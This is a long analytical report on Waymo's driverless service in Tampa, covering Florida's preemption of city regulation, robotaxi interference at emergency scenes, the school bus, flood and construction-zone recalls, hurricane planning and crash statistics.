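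As of 18 June, Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, knew of no reported Florida court decision on an injury claim involving a fully autonomous vehicle. When a human driver runs a red light and injures someone, the injured person's lawyer has to prove careless driving. With a robotaxi, the lawyer might be able to argue that the software drove carelessly, or might have to prove that its design was defective. Proving a defect would be far more expensive and would depend on obtaining Waymo's records.

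The city could send police to the crash and check that the traffic light was working. Its mobility department could ask Waymo for an explanation but couldn't require one. The city also couldn't suspend the service or make Waymo put a safety driver back in the car.

### Two bills to put a human back on board

At the start of 2026, two Florida legislators proposed requiring a human aboard autonomous vehicles again in some cases. Representative Angie Nixon's HB 1469 would have affected Waymo directly. The bill, *An act relating to autonomous vehicle safety* (Florida House of Representatives, 2026), would have barred autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers or goods for hire, or engaging in interstate commerce, without a licensed human aboard to monitor the vehicle and take control if necessary. The bill would have taken effect on 1 July, a week before Waymo announced that its Tampa cars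 would go driverless.

HB 1469 amended section 319.145 but not section 316.85, which includes the rule that a fully autonomous vehicle needs no licensed operator "notwithstanding any other law". Waymo could have argued that this rule still prevailed. A judge might well have preferred the newer and more specific requirement, but the omission made a lawsuit more likely, and a few more lines in the bill could have prevented one.

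Senator Tracie Davis's *SB 1258* (Florida Senate, 2026) would have required a licensed human in any autonomous vehicle that delivers commercial goods directly to a home or business. It would not have regulated robotaxi rides, but it would have required the state's highway safety department to report on how the technology was affecting public safety and transport jobs. For Tampa, that report might have been more useful than the delivery rule.

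Both bills died when the regular session ended on 13 March 2026, as unfinished bills do, without a recorded committee vote. HB 1469 had been in the House's Government Operations Subcommittee since 15 January, and the Florida Senate's *HB 1469* (2026) lists no further action until the bill died there. SB 1258 died in the Senate's Transportation Committee, the first of three committees it needed to pass. Legislators seem to have had little enthusiasm for the proposals, but they didn't vote them down.

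A much broader transport bill, SB 1220, would have given the cars more protection. As the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) described it in February, the bill would have made it a felony to shoot into an autonomous vehicle or deliberately cause more than $200 of damage to one. It passed its committees but also died on 13 March, while the two chambers were still sending it back and forth.

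A new legislature opened on 17 November. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reported that the new House Speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent, after two years of deferring to the federal government. Garrison was concerned about AI in general, and no new robotaxi bill appears to have followed by early December.

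### What the city can still do

Tampa still manages its own streets. It can retime traffic lights, put up signs, and close a road for a parade or a burst pipe, and Waymo's cars must comply like any other car. In that sense, Clendenin was right that the company must follow the city's rules. A closure that applied only to driverless cars would be much harder to defend, because it would look like a requirement on autonomous vehicles. For a big event, the city's best option is to agree with Waymo in advance on pick-up points and streets to avoid.

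Airports and seaports have more freedom. Subsection (6) lets them charge robotaxi companies reasonable fees, in line with what similar companies pay, and decide where the cars wait and pick up passengers. But the Hillsborough County Aviation Authority runs Tampa's airport, so the city doesn't have those powers there either.

Police can write crash reports and citations, and the citation data goes to the state and the county's clerk of courts. For stalls and near misses, the city depends on data that Waymo chooses to share. A good data-sharing agreement would cover every blocked lane and how long Waymo took to clear it. But Waymo could refuse to renew the agreement after a bad month, when the city would most want the figures.

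City officials said in November 2025 that Waymo was coming "at no cost to the city", Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported. Tampa may not have paid for the launch, but it would pay for an hour that a police officer spends directing traffic around a stalled car. The city can't recover that money with a charge on rides, like the one Atlanta's drivers' union proposed.

### One statewide rule or local control

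Robotaxi trips cross city limits, which is a good practical reason for a statewide rule. Waymo was already looking at Pinellas County in August. If Tampa, St. Petersburg and their counties each set their own equipment and staffing rules, a car could be legal at one end of a trip and illegal at the other. Few cities employ engineers who can judge an automated driving system. A council might also block a service to protect local taxi drivers, and if the cars are safer, more people would die as a result.

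These are good reasons for the state, rather than cities, to regulate robotaxis, but Florida has done only part of that job. The legislature could require every robotaxi company to report stalls, or to answer a fire chief's call within a minute, and either rule would be as uniform as the present one. Preemption is harder to defend when the state takes a power from cities and leaves much of it unused.

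Local officials know which underpass floods and which streets the ambulances use, and residents can vote them out. *San Diego City councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (ABC 10 News, 2026) reported that two council members called in September for the return of local control over which vehicles use the city's streets. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported similar calls from local transport officials in November, after an incident at a trolley station and California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving. A city without legal power can still tell Waymo what it knows, but the company has less reason to act on it.

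The state could decide whether the software is fit to drive, while cities set narrower rules on stopping places and incident reports. Tennessee's law on citations is a small example of shared authority, since it gave local police a power over driverless cars without letting cities ban them.

Minnesota has no state law on autonomous vehicles, so Minneapolis could try what Florida forbids. Rogelberg wrote in September that no other American city had proposed anything like Minneapolis's plan for a paid safety monitor in every car. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that Minnesota legislators from both parties had agreed the state needed rules but failed to pass any, and that it was unclear whether cities had the authority to act instead. The ordinance would have taken effect in October 2027, a delay that supporters said would give the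 city time to study the cars.

The Minneapolis City Council approved a driverless vehicle ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, according to *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (Longworth, 2026). Frey's spokesperson had called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to take the decision away from the city. On 15 October, the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, short of the nine votes it needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

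MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported that council member Robin Wonsley promised supporters would try again. In the same week, neighbouring St. Paul told its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data sharing and worker protection. Tampa's council could already order a similar study, but Florida would have to change its law before the council could turn the findings into rules for Waymo.

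## Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Tampa can't set rules for how a Waymo behaves at a fire or a shooting, so its police and firefighters have to work with procedures the company wrote. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) gives the procedures for the Jaguar I-PACE. Waymo publishes a separate guide for the Ojai, so Tampa's crews may need to know two sets of instructions.

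### What the car should do on its own

The driving system identifies emergency vehicles by their appearance, sirens and flashing lights. Waymo says it designed the cars to yield "as appropriate" to any emergency vehicle, whether parked or moving in any direction. If a police car behind a Waymo flashes its lights, the Waymo should pull over in a safe place and stay there until the stop is over. Waymo's staff can remotely unlock the doors, lower the windows and ask the officer whether the car may continue.

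The guide is much vaguer about how the car responds to an officer standing in the road. Waymo says it designed the car to respond to "customary" instructions from first responders, but it doesn't list the gestures or say how often the car gets them right. The guide doesn't mention flares or police tape. Flares probably count among the "temporary traffic control devices" that the sensors are supposed to detect. Tape is harder to classify because it is thin, sags, and can be tied to almost anything.

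Hand signals are difficult for driverless cars because they can contradict the other rules of the road. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the software has to pick out the officer, interpret the gesture, work out which car it is for, and follow it instead of the light.

Waymo's software can request help from remote staff when it can't reliably interpret a situation. They pass anything involving first responders to an event response team, which talks to the officer and can confirm that the car will stay where it is. Waymo can also send roadside staff to the scene. These arrangements worked after a Waymo struck a child near a California school in January 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

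Remote staff can't help if the software misreads a scene with high confidence and never contacts them. They also make mistakes. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported an NTSB finding that one of them wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that it could pass a school bus. In a large emergency, many cars may need help at once, as they did in San Francisco's blackout.

### Stopping a car is easier than moving it

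| What the responder wants | What to do | Does Waymo have to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the car from driving off | Open a door and leave it open | Only to unlock it; a responder in a hurry can break a window |
| Speak to Waymo's staff | Call the 24-hour hotline, scan the code on a side window, or press a button on the steering wheel | Yes |
| Drive the car away | Ask staff to authorise manual mode, then change gear | Yes |
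| Turn the car off | Leave autonomous mode and press the start-stop button, or cut the 12-volt battery cables | Not if the responder cuts the cables |
| Clear the road when nobody at Waymo can be reached | Use any suitable means, probably damaging the sensors | No |

Any officer can keep a Waymo from driving itself by opening a door, but the car may still roll, so the guide tells responders to chock the wheels. Driving the car away takes longer, and a stopped car is often the one blocking the ambulance. The gear selector and parking brake don't respond to a person in autonomous mode, so officers have to reach Waymo's staff, identify themselves and perhaps prove who they are. This makes it harder for a thief to drive off in an empty car, but it also makes the time needed to clear a road depend on how quickly Waymo answers the phone.

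Rules that California approved on 28 April 2026 require driverless-car companies to respond to emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Florida has no equivalent rule, so Tampa's crews can rely only on Waymo's promise that someone is available at all hours.

Even when the procedure works, it occupies a responder. After a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas, a county deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, reported on the body camera video in June.

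### The mass shooting in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. The first 911 call came at 1:58 am. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told a council hearing on 29 April that a Waymo stopped in the middle of a nearby street about eight minutes after the call and blocked an ambulance. The Austin Chronicle covered the hearing.

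Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that the car was on its way to pick up a rider when it reached a road blockage and began a U-turn. Waymo said an ambulance appeared during the turn, and the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby officer". This fits the video, which shows the car sideways across the road, but "yielded" is generous because stopping halfway through a U-turn made the car a barrier. Stopping is often the right way to yield, but most human drivers would probably have finished the turn or backed up here.

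The ambulance found another route. Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, reported that a police officer got into the Waymo and told its operator that the car had to move. The officer took control and drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving, according to the Texas Tribune. Robert Luckritz, who runs the ambulance service, didn't believe the delay had affected any patient, noting that the first responders had arrived within 57 seconds and that more than 20 units had attended. The same delay could matter much more if only one ambulance were responding to a single patient.

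A longer blockage a few minutes later got less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos were stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances were queuing behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light cycled several times. The Waymos moved only after responders contacted remote assistance. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the hearing that his department had noticed this weakness in July 2023, and that automated vehicles were following traffic signals more than officers' directions.

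Austin also expects companies to set up a geofence, a digital boundary that keeps their cars out, about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. Patterson said the geofence on 1 March was late and "significantly smaller" than that. A prompt geofence might have kept the second group of cars away, whether or not they could read hand signals.

At the same hearing, Battalion Chief Matt Holmes described a Waymo that entered a fire scene in October 2025 and backed over a hose. The car got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. This endangered the firefighters as well as getting in their way.

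Waymo didn't send anyone to the hearing. Axios' *Waymo will skip public meeting on ambulance-blocking robotaxi* (2026) reported before the meeting that the company said it had already answered officials' questions in private. Waymo told the Chronicle that it had given them a "detailed and confidential overview", including lessons learned and planned improvements. Austin's officials may therefore know what Waymo intended to change, but a fire chief in Tampa has no public document describing those plans to compare with what the cars do now.

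### The police tape in Phoenix

On the night of 20 November 2026, a Waymo reached police tape in Phoenix, Arizona, where officers were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that police and the company disagree about what happened next. According to police, the Waymo drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection, and an officer contacted Waymo's support staff, who guided it out remotely.

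Waymo said the empty car had stopped while trying to turn right. An officer then ran tape from a traffic pole to the rear bumper of a patrol SUV. The tape came off the bumper and fell to the road in front of the Waymo, which inched forward. The officer stepped in front of the car and signalled it to stop, and it did. After a call to Waymo, the car backed up and left by another street.

*Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (Christiansen, 2026) describes the car crossing the tape into a blocked intersection. By this summary, the video supports the police. Waymo could help settle the matter by releasing footage from the car's own cameras.

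Even if Waymo's version is accurate, the car made a mistake. The software seems to have treated the fallen tape as the removal of an obstacle, but a driver who had just watched an officer put up the tape would have known that the road was still closed. The car did obey the officer's signal to stop, unlike the cars in Austin that ignored signals to go. That may be because the software has to stop for a person directly in front of the car anyway, whereas driving on against a red light requires it to understand the gesture.

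### What NHTSA asked the companies to do

NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, the day Waymo announced that its Tampa cars would no longer have safety drivers. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison gave no count of the cases, so readers can't judge from the letter how common they are.

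Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the term safety engineers use when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The letter also rejected the usual defence that such scenes are "edge cases", meaning events too rare or strange to plan for. The objection seems right, since any large city has fires and crashes every day.

The agency told developers to work on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. In the Tampa area, WHNZ's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) wrongly reported that companies had to make the changes by then, and the headline of The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* made the same error. The letter set no date for a fix. Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026), written for the law firm Holland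 & Knight, noted that the letter also named no company and set no performance standard. But Morrison warned that NHTSA would keep using its enforcement powers against developers who failed to address significant safety concerns.

Waymo was the main target, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), and it declined to comment. As of 15 July, NHTSA hadn't opened a formal investigation into the pattern, though it often does for similar concerns. Neither the agency nor the companies seem to have published an account of the July meetings, so it isn't clear what Waymo offered to change. Zoox, a rival, had the same problem and recalled its software because a car drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene, according to *Mid-Summer News*, a newsletter on automated vehicle safety.

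On 30 July, NHTSA invited comments on new federal guidance, including how the cars should interact with emergency responders. The letter didn't prompt this guidance, which the agency had already started drafting by 8 July, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the NHTSA press release that came with the letter. City transport officials submitted their recommendations in September in NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). NHTSA's July package also allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, so the agency was helping the industry to grow before it had a standard for emergency scenes.

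A bill in Congress, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would go further. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced it in late July. According to Fischer's summary, companies would have to answer a hotline within 30 seconds, and their cars would have to obey geofence notices within two minutes, for up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. The bill would give Tampa's fire chief powers that Florida has not granted. However, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* cautioned that members of Congress facing midterm elections might see little benefit in voting on such a contentious subject.

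### What Tampa's responders have learned

Waymo brought a car to Tampa Fire Rescue's training facility on 18 February 2026. The department's executive staff, Tampa Police and Hillsborough County Fire Rescue learned about the car's main features, safety systems and "important operational details", Tampa Bay 28 reported. Tampa Fire Rescue said it hoped the session would help officials respond safely if one of the cars was "ever involved in an emergency situation".

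That description fits a crash or battery fire in a Waymo better than a Waymo blocking the way to another emergency. The session may have covered both, but the public account doesn't mention hand signals, geofences or how to take manual control. It is also unclear how many of the firefighters and patrol officers who would encounter a stalled car have since had the training.

First responders could take a free online course that Waymo created with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices. Its three modules cover how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, how to approach a driverless car, and how to free passengers or disconnect the battery (GHSA, 2025). The course takes about half an hour and also covers officers directing traffic by hand, according to *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*.

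Training can shorten a blockage. The Austin officer, for example, cleared the first Waymo quickly, and better training might have led the crews at Sixth and Guadalupe to call Waymo sooner instead of waving for several minutes. Firefighters who know to open a door and chock the wheels can also keep a car from going farther over a hose.

But training helps only once a car is already in the way. Only Waymo can improve how the software recognises a closed road or an officer's gesture, set up a geofence in time, and hire enough people to answer when several crews call at once. These measures should come first, because calls to Waymo take police officers away from the emergency.

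No report of a Waymo obstructing emergency crews in Tampa appears to have been published by early December 2026. In October, *University of Tampa students recall a Waymo ride gone wrong* (Brisk, 2026) reported that a Waymo drove into oncoming traffic after a Buccaneers football game, but this wasn't at an emergency scene. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring, but the service is no more than three months old and Tampa has no public record where such incidents would appear.

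Austin has an online dashboard of incidents involving automated vehicles, even though Texas, like Florida, bars its cities from regulating the cars. The Chronicle reported after the April hearing that the dashboard had logged 248 incidents since 2023. The city doesn't verify the submissions, so the total is a rough guide at best. Tampa could probably start a better log without breaking state law, because it would require nothing from Waymo. Fire and police crews would only have to record when a car blocked them, when they called the hotline, when someone answered, and when the road was clear.

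## School buses, flooded roads, construction zones and storms

When Waymo opened to the public in Tampa, FOX 13 Tampa Bay reminded viewers that its cars had had problems with fireworks in San Francisco, flooded roads in Atlanta and school buses in Austin. CBT News' *Waymo launching driverless rides in four new cities*, which covered the July announcement, had also listed freeway construction zones. The July 2026 fireworks incident got only that brief mention. The other three problems each led to a recall, which required Waymo to give NHTSA a written account of what went wrong. Waymo wrote these accounts itself, but they are much more specific than the news reports.

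### Stopped school buses

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. The Waymo stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near the children and drove off past the stop arm on the other side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

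In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature to stop them blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next, so a Waymo waiting for a stopped school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Better sensors would probably not have helped, because the software detected the bus but applied the wrong rule to it.

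The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo had already sent them a correction between 5 and 17 November that prioritized waiting for a bus with flashing lights over clearing the way. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its engineers will face the same conflict when they respond to NHTSA's demand that the cars stop blocking ambulances, because a car that clears the road more readily for an ambulance must still wait for a school bus.

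Waymos continued to pass school buses after the correction. Austin's school district told NHTSA of five incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain an incident on 1 December, which the district cited as proof that the changes hadn't worked (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times*, 2025). The district had documented 23 incidents by late January (Education Week, 2026), and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* described one more on 25 March.

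On 12 January, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the bus during the same stop. Correcting the August fault could not have prevented this, because the software had stopped the car and referred the question to a worker. The November update may therefore have fixed that fault while Waymos kept passing buses for other reasons.

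On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to review whether an earlier fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. But the August release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Even a much safer fleet could have had most of its incidents after the fix.

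A fair test would compare the number of illegal passings with the number of stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of stopped buses in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). But according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency has marked the total incident count confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a record of the offence, which cameras on Austin's buses provide.

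Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, and the company refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked what standard a company should use to decide when to take a fleet off the road if it is provably breaking traffic rules, and noted that Waymo could have put safety drivers back in the cars instead. Waymo told Axios it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but it hasn't published the rate that would support this. If Waymo was right, a pause might have put some passengers into cars whose drivers were more likely to illegally pass a school bus. Still, pausing for a few hours a day would have been a small sacrifice while Waymo checked whether its belief was correct.

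### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away but injured nobody, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for floodwater on higher-speed roads, and left the form's space for a cause blank. Judging depth is probably part of the difficulty, since cameras and lidar detect the surface of muddy water but not the road beneath it. However, the software had recognised the danger, so it should have stopped the car until someone could confirm the road was passable. Its designers may have worried that a sudden stop on a fast road would cause a rear-end crash, which is a reasonable concern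 but would not have justified driving into the water.

Waymo decided on a recall four days later. It covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system, so the defect is relevant to Tampa whichever generation the cars there use. The school bus recall covered only the fifth generation.

Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places that might flood. On the day of the incident, it tightened its weather restrictions and changed the cars' maps. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reported that the aim was to limit access to higher-speed roads where flash flooding might occur. These changes make a car less likely to encounter floodwater, but they don't make it stop if it does. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and told the company to submit an amended report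 describing it.

The restrictions don't seem to have been enough. By 22 May, about two weeks after the recall, Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspensions to extreme weather and to Waymos driving into flooded areas. Suspending service is a crude solution, but it works as long as the company acts before the streets flood.

### Construction zones and the freeway suspensions

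Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. The first six incidents were in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The Washington Times reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, described trouble near where several lanes merged.

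In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes for its cars entering freeway construction zones. The software sometimes failed to recognise a zone, and it sometimes put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of one, though both could happen together. In the second case, a car squeezed by merging traffic might move into a lane that was empty only because workers had closed it.

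The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles that could drive on freeways without a safety driver. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down if they might already be inside one. Waymo separately gave remote assistance more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
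| 11 and 19 April | Six construction-zone incidents in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on every driverless car |
| 17 June | Waymo files the recall |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
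| 29 July | Reports that riders are returning to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |

When riders returned in July, a Waymo spokeswoman said the company had improved its cars' performance around highway construction, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). The November incidents showed that the improvement was incomplete. Three known incursions in just over three months is a slower pace than 13 in five weeks, but nobody outside the company can tell how much safer the cars had become without knowing how many freeway miles they drove in each period.

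California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permits there, called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". They had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order applied only in California, despite that headline. Waymo chose to extend the suspension to its other freeway markets, which ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) listed as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

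Waymo said the incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It is still testing on freeways with safety drivers. California's ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Freeway rides were still suspended on 20 November, according to *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026), and there appear to be no reports of their return by early December.

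The freeway suspension did not affect Tampa's riders, because Waymo had never offered them freeway trips. It could matter more if the company connects Tampa with St. Petersburg, since a main route across the bay is an interstate. By not requiring a permit, Florida also gave up control over such suspensions. California's regulator could take driverless Waymos off the state's freeways six days after three of them drove into a work zone, but the cars left Miami's freeways only because Waymo chose to remove them.

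The recall covered only freeways, so it doesn't show how well the cars handle construction zones on Tampa's surface streets. Lower speeds there give a car more time to stop, but a city crew may put out a few cones for an hour without the advance notice that a planned freeway closure gets.

### One software release in thousands of cars

Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely. It corrected the school bus fault across the fleet in 12 days, sent out the construction-zone update in 13, and changed its flood restrictions within a day. Ordinary carmakers can wait years for customers to bring in recalled vehicles, and some customers never do. Waymo's quick updates are the strongest evidence for Farrah's claim that fleets learn.

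A software release can also spread a fault across the fleet. The August 2025 release was meant to change how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, but it also put the school bus error into more than 3,000 cars. Waymo normally releases software in stages so that its staff can spot a problem while few cars have it. But the first school bus incident that the company linked to the fault happened on 22 September, after the release had reached most of the fleet. A staged release catches only faults that appear during the early stages, and a fault that depends on a rare combination of circumstances may not appear in time.

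Shared software can also concentrate mistakes in one place. Suppose each human driver has a 1% chance of misreading the cones at any construction site. If ten people drive past each of 100 sites, about ten of them will make a mistake, mostly at different sites. Now suppose a fleet's software misreads the cones at one site in 100, and ten robotaxis pass each site. The total is again ten mistakes, but they all happen at the same site, which is much harder for a road crew or a police department to deal with. Seven Waymos entering closed lanes in one day looks more like this kind of cluster than like scattered human mistakes.

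Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. This caution can block a city's streets when hundreds of cars wait for an answer at once. During San Francisco's blackout, the cars got through 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but so many stalled that Waymo planned another update for the whole fleet.

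These updates limit the value of Tampa's supervised tests. Before July 2026, safety drivers in Waymo's Tampa cars monitored software that later releases will replace. Waymo can check a new release in simulation and with safety drivers elsewhere, but a successful test in Tampa in spring is only indirect evidence about the version driving there in winter.

### Heavy rain, storm surge and hurricanes in Tampa

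Waymo opened in Tampa in the middle of the Atlantic hurricane season, in a city where a summer thunderstorm can flood a street within minutes. Among its federal filings on these three defects, Waymo described its severe-weather practice in the most detail in the flood recall. It said it restricts when and where the cars drive if there is an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. It will also suspend service across a whole city, as it did in May.

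The filing doesn't give the rainfall or forecast that triggers a restriction, or identify the roads that Waymo removed from its maps. It also doesn't explain what happens to a passenger whose route becomes unsafe during a ride. Tampa's emergency managers would need those details to account for the cars in their plans.

Sudden rain may be the hardest case. Forecasters can warn that afternoon storms are likely without knowing which streets will flood. Waymo can stop taking bookings when the rain starts, but cars already on the road have to reach a dry place to park. Keeping to surface streets doesn't remove the risk, because they can have 40 mph limits like the road in San Antonio. It is also unclear from the recall how the cars respond to deep water on slower residential streets.

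Storm surge, the seawater that a storm's winds push ashore, can flood a waterfront street while no rain is falling there, so a restriction based only on rainfall might not apply. Waymo's service area includes the Channel District and Water Street, both beside the water. Forecasters can usually warn of a dangerous surge a day or more ahead. That should give Waymo enough time to close the service and move its cars inland, provided it has somewhere to put them.

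Slavik asked what a driverless car would do with a hurricane approaching. An empty car should be parked on high ground, but helping residents leave is harder. Waymo's Tampa service can't drive anyone out of the region, because its cars stay within a limited zone and off the interstates. They could still take people without cars to a shelter or an evacuation bus while conditions were safe. Those people would need to know in advance when the last ride would leave, and would be unwise to depend on Waymo until it commits to a time.

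An evacuation could also combine several of the situations that Waymo's cars have handled badly. Police may wave traffic through red lights, and crews may close roads at short notice. After the storm, traffic signals could be out across the city and some streets could still be flooded. Because Waymo's cars all run much the same software, many of them could make the same mistake.

After a hurricane, the safest course would be to keep the fleet parked until crews had cleared the main roads and restored most of the signals. Tampa probably couldn't order Waymo to do this. But before the next hurricane season, it could ask the company to agree on how much notice it will give before suspending service, where the cars will go, and who decides when service resumes.

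## What the crash statistics show

Waymo's recalls identify particular software faults, but they don't show whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers. When it opened in Tampa, Waymo said its cars were involved in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers were. In August, Gomez had cited a figure from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) showing a 68% reduction in police-reported crashes. The IIHS is a research group funded by American car insurers.

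The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. Waymo counted only the worst crashes, up to March 2026. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers every crash that a person would probably have reported to the police, up to the end of 2024. It is a preprint submitted to a journal.

### The numbers behind 94% and 68%

| | Waymo's 94% | Waymo's newest figure, 95% | IIHS's 68% |
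|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 220.6 million | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Period | Up to March 2026 | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Areas | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same five | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin |
| Crashes counted | Serious injury or death | Serious injury or death | Bad enough to report to police |
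| Waymo's crashes | 3 | 3 | 64 |
| Human benchmark, per million miles | 0.23 | 0.21 | 4.06 |
| 95% confidence interval | 82% to 99% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |

The human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or three instead of about 50. A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. The intervals for Waymo's two figures are based on those small counts and don't account for error in the benchmark, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

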